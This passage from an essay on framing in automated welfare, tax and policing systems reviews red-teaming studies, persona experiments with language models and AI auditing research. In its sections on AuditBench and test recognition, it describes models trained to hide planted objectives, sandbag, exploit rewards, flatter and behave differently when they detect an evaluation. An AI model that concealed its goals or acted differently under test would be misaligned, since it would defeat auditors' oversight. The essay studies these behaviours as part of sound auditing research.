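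The researchers also compared how much the instructions and the target model affect an attack's success. A typical change in the harm named (one standard deviation in their statistical model) shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target shifts them by about 1.31. For an attack with a 17% chance of success, roughly the average here, the first shift would raise the chance to about 20% and the second to about 21%. They conclude that the risks an exercise covers are largely a design decision, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms nobody told the testers to look for.

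That conclusion seems right, but the comparison covers only three kinds of harm and five models, so reporting it to two decimal places overstates its precision. The instructions and the target together explain only about a tenth of the variation in success. The five targets also have open weights, so they may be less typical of commercial chatbots. The main patterns were the same in a further test with a proprietary frontier model, which was a stronger attacker than the original one and a harder target than the other five.

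### Which effects the researchers assigned

Feffer and colleagues chose the kind of harm and the level of detail for each set of instructions, so they can treat those differences as experimental results. They did not assign the examples, the definitions of harm or the length of the instructions, and only recorded them afterwards.

| Feature, recorded afterwards | Share of attacks that succeeded |
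|---|---|
| Examples of harm: present / absent | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: present / absent | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |

The gap between documents with and without examples is larger than any average effect of detail, but it is weaker evidence. The rewriting did not add or remove examples, so each of the five original documents had them in every version or in none. The averages imply that about two of the five had them. The comparison is therefore between two organizations' documents and three others', which also differ in tone, rules and purpose. The comparison for definitions has the same problem. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and adding and deleting examples within one document could settle it.

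The assigned effects are also uncertain because there were only 15 sets of instructions at each level of detail, and the statistical model does not account for one set being unusually good or bad. A gap of two percentage points between levels could be partly due to chance differences among a few sets.

Whether this is a framing effect is also debatable. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic experiments, people responded differently to the same gamble when it was described as a gain or as a loss. Instructions to look for psychological instead of physical harm, by contrast, ask for different attacks, so one would expect different success rates even if wording had no influence. The experiment is better evidence for an effect of scope than for an effect of framing.

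Neither this study nor Balagopalan and colleagues' compares a threat frame with a rights-holder frame. The labelling experiment counted only violations in both conditions, and every tester in the red-teaming experiment played an attacker. No tester was told to pose as an honest claimant with irregular wages and count the wrongful refusals.

### Is red-teaming a form of securitization?

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that companies' red-teaming is itself a securitization practice. They start from a gap between what companies can test and what governments want to hear. A company trains its model on human preferences and then red-teams it to find what the training missed, but neither step can guarantee safety. The preferences are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, the model may generalize from them wrongly, and testers can try only a tiny share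 of possible conversations.

On this account, companies fill the gap with announcements about responsible development, and the routine of training and testing makes the announcements credible. Spelda and Stritecky compare this routine to those Bigo studied in migration and counterterrorism, where professionals manage public unease. They argue that the practice prepared the way for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave red-teaming a role in identifying dangerous capabilities. The government rescinded the order in January 2025. They also discuss the criticism, from an earlier paper by Feffer and others, that red-teaming can become "security theater".

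Feffer and colleagues' experiment supports part of this. If testers find only the harms that their instructions cover, a report of few harms is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But the choice of target model affected the results at least as much as the instructions did, so the exercises also detected differences between systems, which a purely theatrical test would not do.

Securitization theory fits only loosely here. An AI company that says testing has made a risk manageable, and then releases its product in the ordinary way, does nearly the opposite of what a speaker does in the Copenhagen School's account. Bigo's account fits better because it covers routine risk management. But it also seems to fit crash tests and drug trials, which cannot guarantee safety either, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with red-teaming in particular.

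The claim about the executive order also needs more evidence. Spelda and Stritecky consider whether the order included red-teaming because of a successful partnership between government and industry, but they prefer the securitization explanation. They do not show what the drafters read or which alternatives the drafters rejected. Officials may have included red-teaming simply because it finds faults.

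Spelda and Stritecky want more diverse testers and smaller, specialized models, which have fewer tasks to test. Diverse testers would probably notice more kinds of harm, but only if their instructions allowed it. For example, if a company asks a benefit recipient to break its chatbot, that person will still produce attacks.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes red-teaming as an exercise in challenging a plan's assumptions, and says AI companies have narrowed it to a search for flaws in finished models. It proposes that the team start before a model exists, and ask whether the problem needs AI at all and how the project might affect different groups. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised similar objections to Smart Check, but the city ran its pilot anyway, so a red team asking these questions would also need the power to stop a project.

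### Giving a language model a role

Language models make it easy to test a frame directly, because a researcher can give one model the same file twice and change only the model's role. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do this with people's case files, using a suspicious role and a supportive one, and the nearest match is about email.

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) asked 11 models to decide whether to block each of 2,000 invented emails. Half were phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords and other private data. The models' standing instructions gave them different personas, and the table shows the average results for five of the six personas in the main comparison.

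| Persona | Phishing missed | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The wording of the question about each email could also affect these results, so Litvak varied the persona and the question separately on two Gemini models. A security-minded persona raised the share of phishing caught by 32 percentage points on one model and 37 on the other, much more than a security-minded question did.

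The security persona looks better on an even mix of phishing and legitimate email than it would in an ordinary inbox. Compared with the efficiency persona, it catches 48 more of every 100 phishing emails and blocks 31 more of every 100 legitimate ones. If only 1% of 10,000 emails were phishing, it would catch 48 more phishing emails but wrongly block about 3,070 more legitimate ones, or about 64 for each extra phishing email caught. Few people would accept that ratio for their email, let alone for checks that can suspend someone's benefits.

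The personas also seem to change more than a model's willingness to block email. A model that is only less willing to block should miss more phishing but block less legitimate email. With the efficiency persona, models missed more phishing and also blocked more legitimate email than they did with the minimal instructions. These are averages over very different models, but they suggest that a frame can make a system less accurate as well as more lenient.

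In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had models summarize 200 Swiss court rulings in the role of a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer or a lawyer for either side in a private dispute. Another model scored each summary for bias from 0 to 10, based on what it left out compared with an expert's summary. The judge's summaries averaged about 6.5. The prosecutor's scored 0.15 higher than the judge's, and those of the other three lawyers scored about 0.5 higher than the judge's.

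The prosecutor was therefore almost as even-handed as the judge, although it might seem the most suspicious of these roles. But Cho and colleagues prompted the prosecutor to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires, and the advocates to support their client and rebut the other side. Because the task changed along with the role, their results cannot isolate the effect of the title "prosecutor".

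*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), an experiment on business language, comes closer to changing a single element. It gave eight models ambiguous safety documents from an invented manufacturer, such as a report of rising accidents with a reassuring comment from the safety coordinator. Some prompts had an extra paragraph that made profit the main objective and warned against both needless escalation and missed risks. With that paragraph, models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often, recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases instead of 74.4%, and rated the same risk as less severe.

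The effect exceeded 15 points in two models and was close to zero in three. In a follow-up on four models without the warnings, a profit objective raised dismissals by 8.3 points, while an objective of safety alone had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the direction of the objective matters. That may be right, but "reasonable diligence" raised dismissals by 6.1 points and "sound business judgment" by 7.2, and neither differed clearly from profit. Any general business objective might therefore produce some of the effect. The null result for safety is also hard to interpret because models that already recommend telling the board in three quarters of cases may have little room to become more cautious.

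Because every model escalated a clear danger whatever its objective, So deliberately used borderline documents. Other work also suggests that wording matters less when a rule leaves little to decide. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), researchers added emotional stories to immigration cases with explicit rules, such as a filing deadline or a minimum income. The stories changed outcomes by 0.8 percentage points overall and had no effect on six of the eight models. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that the wording of a model's standing instructions affected its judgments of rule violations, but the rule's text and purpose still shaped them.

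Giving labellers a suspicious role would therefore probably have little effect on how they judge whether someone applied before a deadline, but it could have a much larger effect on how they judge whether an application looks odd enough to investigate.

### The missing experiment

A direct test could use 600 benefit files, of which 100 contain an overpayment, 100 an underpayment and 400 no error. Ideally, the files would come from random checks, like those CNAF uses for its labels. Each model would read every file in three roles: an officer who protects public money from false claims, an officer who makes sure people receive what they are owed, and an officer who checks whether the amount is right. All three roles would have the same benefit rules, working steps and list of possible actions, ranging from paying arrears to opening an investigation. The researchers would write perhaps ten versions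 of each role, so that a quirk of phrasing is not mistaken for an effect of the frame.

They would then count how many of the 400 correct files each role wrongly flagged, and how many overpayments and underpayments it missed. If the suspicious role only lowered the threshold, it would find more overpayments and flag more correct files. If it also missed underpayments that the supportive role found, the frame would have changed what the model looked for. CNAF openly chose what to look for when it trained its score on overpayments alone, but here nobody would have specified the change.

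Another version of the prompts could specify how to weigh errors, for example by counting five wrongful flags as equal to one missed case. If the roles then gave the same results, the frame would have worked mainly by changing how people weighed errors, and an office could correct it by setting the ratio. If the gap remained, the office would have to change the role itself.

The files should include both clear and borderline cases, and some could come in pairs that differ by one sentence. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gives a customer assistant an open or hidden sales target and varies a single sentence from the customer, such as one about whether money is tight. In benefit files, the sentence could be about whether the claimant understands the form. This would show whether a suspicious role is harder on claimants who are confused than on those who seem sure of themselves.

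The same files could go to human caseworkers, whose reactions may differ from a model's. Each caseworker should read any given file in only one role, because someone who has already read it as a fraud inspector can't easily read it afresh.

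## Inferring the frame from a system's behaviour

In an experiment, researchers choose the frame and see what it changes, but an auditor of a system already in use has to infer the frame from the system's behaviour. Suppose the auditor can see whom a benefits office checks and can submit test files, but has no minutes or memos and nobody to interview.

### From a threshold back to a cost ratio

An observer can also use the threshold formula to infer an office's cost ratio from the groups it checks. In the earlier example of 10,000 claimants, an office that checks only group A has a cost ratio between about 0.7 and 9, and one that also checks group B has a ratio between 9 and 109.

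These ranges are wide because no claimant falls between the groups, but test files that do can narrow them. If the office checks a file with a 5% chance of a wrong payment but not one with a 4% chance, its ratio is between 19 and 24.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how much evidence this kind of inference needs. Their observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The aim is to find c, the cost of a false alarm as a share of the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed case. Since c is also the threshold, the cost ratio is (1 − c)/c. The number of decisions the observer must see is proportional to

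1 / (d × ε),

where ε is the margin of error and d measures how many cases lie near the threshold. Halving the margin of error takes twice as many decisions. Clear cases are useless, because every doctor would treat a certain heart attack, whatever they thought of false alarms. An auditor therefore learns little about the ratio from an obvious forgery and much more from a borderline claim.

The calculation needs accurate probabilities. An auditor who trusted the scores of Amsterdam's Smart Check would have inferred a ratio of 0.8, when the real ratio may have been about ten. An auditor also has to know what happens to the people selected.

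This inference also requires that the office be free to choose how many people it checks. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) simulated audits by the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), by selecting the top 0.644% of taxpayers in a ranking, which matched the average audit rate from 2010 to 2014. If the last person selected had a 90% chance of having misreported, the formula would imply that the agency considers one needless audit as bad as nine missed cases. It is much more likely that the agency didn't have enough auditors to check more people.

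A choice between two decision-makers can also reveal a range for how seriously an institution takes one error relative to another. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges with the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool whose thresholds have no recorded origin. Judges outperform the tool if a wrongful flag is at least about as serious as a missed case, and for new violent crime they do so even if it is only 0.35 times as serious. A court that knew this and still relied on the score alone would be treating wrongful flags as the less serious error.

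### Why many goals fit the same behavior

Offices with different motives can have the same cost ratio, so the ratio does not reveal the motive. In the earlier example, an office that weighs both errors equally and the revenue office, which wants each check to pay for itself, both select group A. A test file with a 30% chance of a wrong payment would distinguish them, because only the revenue office, with its threshold of 0.15, would check it. But a third office might worry about families running up debts, and consider a missed overpayment about 5.7 times as bad as a needless check. Its threshold would also be 0.15, so it would check exactly the same files as the revenue office.

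Computer scientists meet this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. They usually write a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that behavior depends on two unknowns, the goal R and the "planner" p that turns the goal into a policy:

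π = p(R).

The observer sees only the system's policy, π. For any goal, some planner would produce the same behavior, so observation alone cannot rule out any goal.

An office that checks groups A and B might be competently protecting public money. It might instead want to leave wrong payments alone and be so consistently bad at it that it does the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second explanation, absurd as it is. Reversing both the goal and the planner, which turns the goal into actions, gives an explanation about as simple as the original, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

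One of the simplest explanations is that the office has no goal and is just working through a list somebody drew up years ago. This would be a strange account of a person's behaviour, but it is quite plausible for an institution, and it resembles the Paris School's view of instruments that keep applying an old idea of the threat.

People still judge each other's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have got these from observation alone. An auditor needs such assumptions too, and should state them. Auditors have less to infer about a trained model than about the office that ordered it, because the training code shows how the target became a score, while no comparable record shows how the office's aims became the target.

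Many reward functions can fit an agent's behaviour even when the observer knows how the agent plans and has unlimited data, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). For example, a manager could give inspectors points for opening a case and take them back when they close it, with an adjustment for the delay. This would change the rewards without changing the best way to work.

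This ambiguity is often harmless. An auditor who only wants to predict next year's checks can use any goal that fits the system's behaviour, provided conditions stay the same. But Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward function inferred in one environment may give no guidance in another, even if the two differ only slightly in how actions lead to outcomes.

### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

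The same work suggests watching an agent in several environments. Suppose new software cuts the cost of a check from €150 to €50. The revenue office's threshold falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and it starts checking group B, where 10% of payments are wrong. The office that worries about family debt has little reason to change, because a needless check is as unpleasant for a claimant as before. The two offices were indistinguishable until the cost changed. Auditors can rarely set an office's costs, but they can look for times when its costs or staffing changed and its rules did not.

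Measuring how the decisions affect people also helps. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, consider a program that serves poor households first. Its designers may value the poor more, or they may value everyone equally and expect the poor to gain more. They could even value the rich more, if the poor gained so much that they still came first. An analyst can distinguish these views by combining the ranking with a measure of each household's gains, but not from the ranking alone.

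The researchers applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty program. They estimated how much different households gained in consumption, child health and school attendance, then calculated which values would fit the program's ranking of households. Indigenous households were more likely to receive the program, but they also gained so much more from it that the ranking was consistent with valuing them 11.7% *less* than other households.

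This doesn't mean that officials cared less about indigenous people, since they may not have known who would gain most. Björkegren and colleagues accept that the implied values can differ from the policymakers' own. The method also assigns no value to any outcome the analyst leaves out, so an auditor who didn't measure distress would conclude that the office placed no value on it.

An auditor of a fraud score would need similar data on harm. CNAF's random checks do not measure how an inspection affects a household. The fund could measure this by randomly exempting some high-scoring households from inspection and following both the exempted and the inspected ones.

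### Retraining the model on another target

An auditor with the training data can test how much the choice of target matters. The auditor trains the same kind of model on the same records to predict a different outcome, selects the same number of people with it, and compares the two lists. The more the lists differ, the more the choice of target affected who was selected, even if nobody realised they were making a choice.

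In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) ran this test on people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, an IRS benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods. They found that Black claimants were about three times as likely as others to face an audit.

To find out why, they trained models on audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. One model predicted how much a person had overclaimed in tax credits. The other predicted the person's total underreported tax, including tax on hidden business income. Each model then selected 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate. The researchers also used the errors found in the random audits to calculate whom a perfect selection would include for each target.

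| Basis for selecting 1.45% of claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. The people who underreported most were often business owners who had hidden so much income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, which lead to large overclaims of the credit.

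The table also helps identify the IRS's target, which the agency keeps partly secret. The actual audit rates are close to those of the model that predicts credit overclaims and far from those of the other model, which suggests that the IRS targets overclaims. Public documents support this, describing the main selection program as a search for people who do not qualify for credits. The gap between the two groups is 1.75 percentage points with predicted overclaims but 1.08 with true ones, so uneven prediction errors probably contribute to it along with the choice of target.

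The agency was looking for people who claimed too much in benefits rather than people who paid too little tax. That fits a threat frame, and Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require this priority. But the test can reveal only the target, not why the agency chose it, and money is a strong rival explanation. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, and switching targets would raise the cost of these audits almost tenfold. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but an agency short of experienced auditors might still choose the cheaper audits.

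Black and colleagues made a subtler change in their simulation of all American taxpayers. One model predicted the probability that someone had underreported by more than $200, and the other predicted how much they had underreported.

| | Predicting probability | Predicting amount |
|---|---|---|
| Underreported tax found | $3.05 billion | $10.22 billion |
| Audits finding no significant error | 3.5% | 23.3% |
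| Cost of the audits | $80 million | $500 million |

The probability model selected nobody from the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers. The amount model moved audits toward high earners and found more than three times as much money, but it also increased needless audits from about 39,000 to about 262,000, out of 1,125,000. A designer who wanted to spare low earners would therefore choose a different target from one who wanted to spare honest taxpayers, although both might say they were protecting people's rights.

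The result also depends on what the auditor holds constant. When the researchers limited spending to $125 million instead of fixing the number of audits, the amount model found less money than the probability model ($2.2 billion versus $3.7 billion) because audits of high earners cost more. A fair comparison has to use the limit the office actually faces.

Someone also has to choose the alternative target. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) observes that if several targets are each reasonable, a combination of their predictions is arguably reasonable too, so the auditor may have many versions to compare. The test also needs labels for both targets. Amsterdam could not have used its old investigations to train a model that finds underpaid applicants, because the investigators labelled only whether an application was worth investigating.

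### Looking for an objective that someone planted

Language models allow a different kind of test, because researchers can plant an objective and see whether auditors find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it and to conceal this objective when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that then investigated the model, without being told the objective, found it. Auditors' success also depends on their access to the model. In a 2025 auditing exercise by Jordan Taylor and others, questioning the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

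Human teams cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It tried 16 times with each set of tools.

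| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a second model that generated varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Conversation, and changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Even with ten guesses, the investigator often failed. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had been trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. For that hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped with some easier models, but the best prompting tools did better.

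The result for Petri is the most relevant to framing. Its default scenarios mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read its transcripts identified a model that gave in to users even when the users were wrong in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the transcripts. But they found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 without the transcripts. They asked the models fewer questions of their own, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which other investigators almost never raised. It seems that an auditor who starts from a list of threats can miss other behavior.

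### A frame that nobody is hiding

A planted objective is easier to identify than a frame that a system's makers share. Somebody wrote the objective down, so guesses can be checked against it, and the auditors know there is something to find. They may also have the original model for comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a problem that develops more diffusely may leave no such trace.

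When the people who build and test a system share a frame, there may be no version of the system without that frame to compare it with. The same view of claimants can influence the target, the labels and the tests, and a model that passes the tests will look normal to everyone who holds that view. No one needs to hide the frame, either. CNAF openly states that its score predicts overpayments, so an auditor looking for a secret would find nothing, and an auditor from another fraud department might not think to ask about underpayments.

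Identifying a pattern correctly is hard even when the evidence is clear. One of the 56 models became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy. Similarly, an auditor of a benefits system could see that single parents face more checks and call it bias against them, when the system is looking for overpayments in benefits that single parents often receive.

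Retraining on another target partly makes up for this by providing the missing comparison. It works only if the auditor can think of an alternative target, which is a good reason to include people who have claimed benefits in the audit. In Amsterdam, Hans de Zwart, who was not on the team that built Smart Check, proposed looking for unclaimed welfare.

### When a model can recognize a test

Test files are good evidence only if the system treats them like real ones. A fixed formula such as CNAF's regression does, because it always gives the same score for the same inputs. Office staff are less predictable if they know an audit is under way. Language models can also react to signs of who is asking and why. One of the planted behaviors in *AuditBench* was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone else. Another appeared only when the model's task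 looked like producing synthetic data. Other researchers have studied models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

If a model can recognize tests, a clean audit result that would have been nearly conclusive can become weak evidence. Suppose a model that reads benefit claims treats 20% of confused but honest claimants as suspicious, and an auditor gives it 50 test files from such claimants. If the model behaves the same way in tests, the chance that it treats none of them as suspicious is about one in 70,000. If it recognizes nine out of ten test files and treats those claimants fairly, the problem should appear in only 2% of files, and the auditor has a 36% chance of seeing no cases in 50.

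A model that recognizes a test may still treat test files and real files alike, in which case its test results are valid. But an auditor cannot tell from the test answers alone whether it does. Tools that examine a model's internal activity might help in principle, but in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment they did worse on average than ordinary conversation when the models had been trained more strongly against confessing.

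Auditors can make test files more realistic by basing them on old claims and keeping the original formatting and mistakes. They can also compare the test results with the system's decisions on real claimants. Those decisions are better evidence of how the system behaves in use, but they exist only after it has begun to affect people.

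## What assessments before deployment ask about the problem definition

Many governments require officials to answer written questions before they launch a decision system, and a few good questions could reveal a threat frame with less work than hundreds of test files would take. The earlier cases suggest five: why the designers chose this target, which alternatives they rejected, what harm each kind of error does and to whom, which actions can follow, and who may stop the project.

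Asking about a problem definition can get an agency to explain it. When members of CNAF's ethics committee asked in October 2025 why it predicted only overpayments, the agency gave its reasons. It had begun using data mining fourteen years earlier.

### Purpose and necessity in the data protection assessment

An EU benefits office normally has to complete a data protection impact assessment before it starts scoring claimants. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires one when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In the assessment, the office describes the processing and its purposes, assesses "the necessity and proportionality" of the processing, and sets out the risks to people and how it plans to reduce them.

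To establish necessity, the office has to show only that the processing is necessary for the purpose it states near the top of the form. This could lead to a discussion of alternatives, but the result depends largely on how the office defines that purpose. A score that predicts overpayments passes easily if the purpose is to detect overpayments. If the purpose is to pay every family the right amount, the office has to explain why it looks for overpayments but not underpayments.

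The assessment covers risks to people's rights and freedoms. That scope suits wrongful flags well, but an office can complete the assessment without deciding how many wrongful flags it would accept to avoid one missed case.

The office must seek the views of affected people only "where appropriate". If it concludes that a high risk remains despite its safeguards, it must consult the data protection regulator, which can prohibit the processing. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its assessment had not properly examined the risks to people's rights.

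### Who has to write down what the system optimizes

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies and private providers of public services to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Companies that use AI to score people for credit or for life and health insurance must also complete one. These organizations must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, "the specific risks of harm" to those groups, and their arrangements for human oversight and complaints.

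These organizations describe a use in line with the system's "intended purpose", so they start from a purpose somebody has already chosen. An overpayment score never selects a family that is owed money, so that family might not count as affected.

The Act includes a better question in Annex IV, which sets out what developers of high-risk systems must put in their technical file. The file must state "what the system is designed to optimise for", along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. For CNAF's model, an honest answer would be detecting overpayments of at least €600 over at least six months. Regulators can demand the file, but the developer doesn't have to publish it, and an agency that buys a system may see only the instructions for use.

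The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the assessment was stronger. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, it required detailed plans to reduce harm and an account of the risks to marginalized people. It also barred an organization from using a system if it could not produce such a plan, and gave bodies representing affected people six weeks to respond. The final article includes neither the ban nor the six-week period. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the assessment, notes that the Act now only suggests involving stakeholders, in its introductory text. The ban might not have stopped many systems, since most teams can write a plan, but the six weeks would have given outsiders a chance to question the target.

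### Two forms that ask about alternatives

The Dutch IAMA, which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry, starts earlier in a project. The first version, published in English as *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, 2022), opens with a part called "Why?", where the team states the problem and the objective. Later parts cover the choice of algorithm over alternatives, the use of its output and the effect on fundamental rights. Gerards, Muis and colleagues updated the form in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (February 2026) and describe it as an instrument for discussion and decision-making. Teams can also use it for algorithms that involve no AI, so it could cover a points table like ICE's.

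Of the forms discussed here, this one seems most likely to show how a problem was framed. But Amsterdam completed one for Smart Check, and outside researchers still could not find out why the city had chosen profiling.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has been compulsory since 2020 for many federal systems that make or support decisions about people. It includes the question "Have alternative non-automated processes been considered?", and a department that answers yes must explain why it preferred automation. The form uses the word "clients" for the people affected and includes a question about which of their needs the system will meet. That wording suits a passport office better than a fraud unit, because the people a fraud unit investigates have not requested a service.

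The answers produce an impact score and a level from 1 to 4. Level 3 starts just above 50% and requires approval from the department's deputy head, while level 4 requires approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. A department that earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points gets a 15% reduction in its impact score. A system at 55% would fall to about 47%, which is level 2, and would no longer need the deputy head's approval. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but a department can earn the reduction and still have chosen the wrong target.

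| | EU data protection assessment | AI Act, Article 27 | Dutch IAMA | Canadian assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this target | Purpose of the processing | Purpose taken as given | Problem and objective | Reasons for automating |
| Rejected alternatives | Only through necessity | No | Yes | Yes, non-automated ones |
| Cost of each error | Risks to people's rights | Risks to affected groups | Accuracy, effects on citizens | Size, length and reversibility of effects |
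| Possible actions | Within the description of the processing | Within the description of use | Yes | Yes |
| Who may stop it | Regulator | Nobody named, but a regulator gets the results | The organization itself | Senior officials or ministers, at levels 3 and 4 |

None of the four assessments requires a team to state a cost ratio. An agency can still limit the harm from errors by restricting what a system may do. Canada's immigration department sorts visitor visa applications with a model that can approve the eligibility part of a routine application but cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. If the model misjudges an honest applicant, an officer reviews the file as usual, and the applicant mainly loses time.

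### What public registers show

Agencies could publish their answers in public registers, but register entries mostly just describe the systems. The Dutch Algorithm Register has fields for a system's goal, the considerations behind it, human intervention and risk management. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check lists three advantages and no drawbacks under considerations. It links to the data protection assessment but names the IAMA without linking to it. It states that staff could still send an unflagged application to investigators, but omits the threshold for flagging. The entry describes how the city meant to use the model but not what alternatives it could have built.

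The British government's template for its own register has a field headed "Alternatives considered". Other countries could copy this at little cost.

### The AI Act in December 2026

No agency has to complete an Article 27 assessment yet, because the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems in July 2026. Until those rules apply, no system legally counts as high-risk, so the duty to register such systems has no practical effect either.

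| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone |
| December 2, 2027 | Article 27 and other duties for high-risk uses such as benefits, policing and migration |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' existing high-risk systems, if their design has not changed significantly |
| December 31, 2030 | Deadline for AI in the EU's existing large migration and police databases, including Eurodac |

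Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up their regulators. This is a good reason to give developers more time, because they need standards to test against. It is a weaker reason to delay Article 27, because an office doesn't need a technical standard to describe whom a system affects, though it relies on the developer for some information about risks.

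The 2030 deadline could matter more than the 2027 one. CNAF used its previous model for about six years. If the current model counts as high-risk and its design stays the same, the fund may not have to comply until August 2030.

The amendment also lets agencies reuse parts of their data protection assessment. This saves work, but agencies can also copy over an assumption about the target that nobody questioned in the first assessment. Developers who decide that a system on the Act's list is not high-risk must still register it, but they no longer have to summarize their reasons. They cannot use this exception for systems that profile individuals.

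The questionnaire for Article 27 is still a draft. It follows the structure of the article and is open for public comment until January 15, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (November 16, 2026). *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a civil society paper, criticizes the article's "limited scope" and "minimal procedural safeguards". A template can't widen the scope, but it could include a question about the target.

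### Security, policing and migration

The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police and migration authorities must complete Article 27 assessments, but they will register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Their entries also omit the summaries of rights and data protection assessments that other public bodies must provide.

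The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2025) names asylum and public benefits as areas where AI can profoundly affect rights. Under these rules, the public will be able to read a summary of the assessment for a benefits system but not for an asylum system.

Authorities have good reason to hide some details, since a smuggler who knew which travel patterns raise a score could avoid them. But disclosing a system's target and its list of possible actions would rarely help anyone evade it, and the most important fact about ICE's tool was that "release" was missing from that list.

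Data protection law is also weaker here. The EU directive on police data requires an assessment of risks and safeguards, but it doesn't expressly require the police to assess necessity in that assessment or seek the views of those affected. For exceptional reasons of public security, a regulator can also let an authority use a high-risk AI system before the usual checks. The authority may then not have to report the results of its Article 27 assessment. This exception resembles the exceptional measures in the Copenhagen School's theory, except that the law sets the conditions in advance.

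The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover rules written entirely by people, so a European copy of ICE's points table would probably fall outside the Act. The Act would probably cover a European copy of Chicago's list, though, since the high-risk uses include police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

### "Against Predictive Optimization"

All these forms assume that a project may go ahead once its team has described the risks and planned for them. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) would reverse that assumption for predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

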